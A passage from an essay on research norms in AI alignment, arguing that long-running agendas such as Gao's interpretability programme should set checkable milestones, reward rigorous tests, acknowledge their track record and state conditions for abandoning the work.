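Holdouts use money and computing power that others could use, and they influence students choosing a subject, so we can reasonably expect something in return, beginning with predictions that others can check. Gao offers a goal of this kind in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks that with better measures his approach could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, an early and very small OpenAI language model. One of his readers proposed a laboratory that would fully understand one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four. The plans have no dates, but both have stages at which outsiders could see whether the work had succeeded.

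Colleagues also have to encourage strict tests. Gao points out that a researcher who adopts a stricter test may get results that look no more impressive than earlier ones, so nobody wants to write such papers. He thinks the field should value rigour much more. If reviewers reward only striking results, holdouts will have a reason to avoid the tests that would show whether they should continue.

Holdouts should also admit their agenda's record, as Lakatos required. Arb Research lists some encouraging examples from small agendas. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI safety, published a review of his research in 2025 with his plans for 2026. Max Harms, who had proposed training AI systems to make accepting human correction their only goal, criticized his own proposal in *Serious Flaws in CAST*. Wentworth was less forthcoming in *The Field of AI Alignment*, where he told the researchers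 he was criticizing that they were not his intended audience. He linked to his arguments elsewhere, but anyone he asked to fund or join his separate community would be entitled to a direct answer.

Conditions for leaving are the hardest to state, because a limit like DeepMind's two weeks doesn't help someone who expects an agenda to take ten years. The condition could be a named obstacle that remains after an agreed amount of work, or a rival method that solves the same problem more simply. Someone in Gao's position, for example, might promise to reconsider if his techniques still did not work on any existing model after three years, or after automated researchers had spent a fixed budget trying. He could change the condition later, but he should announce and explain the change before the time is up. A theorist may not be able to offer a condition this concrete, but she could still do as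 Alice did and leave when she can no longer see anything worth trying.
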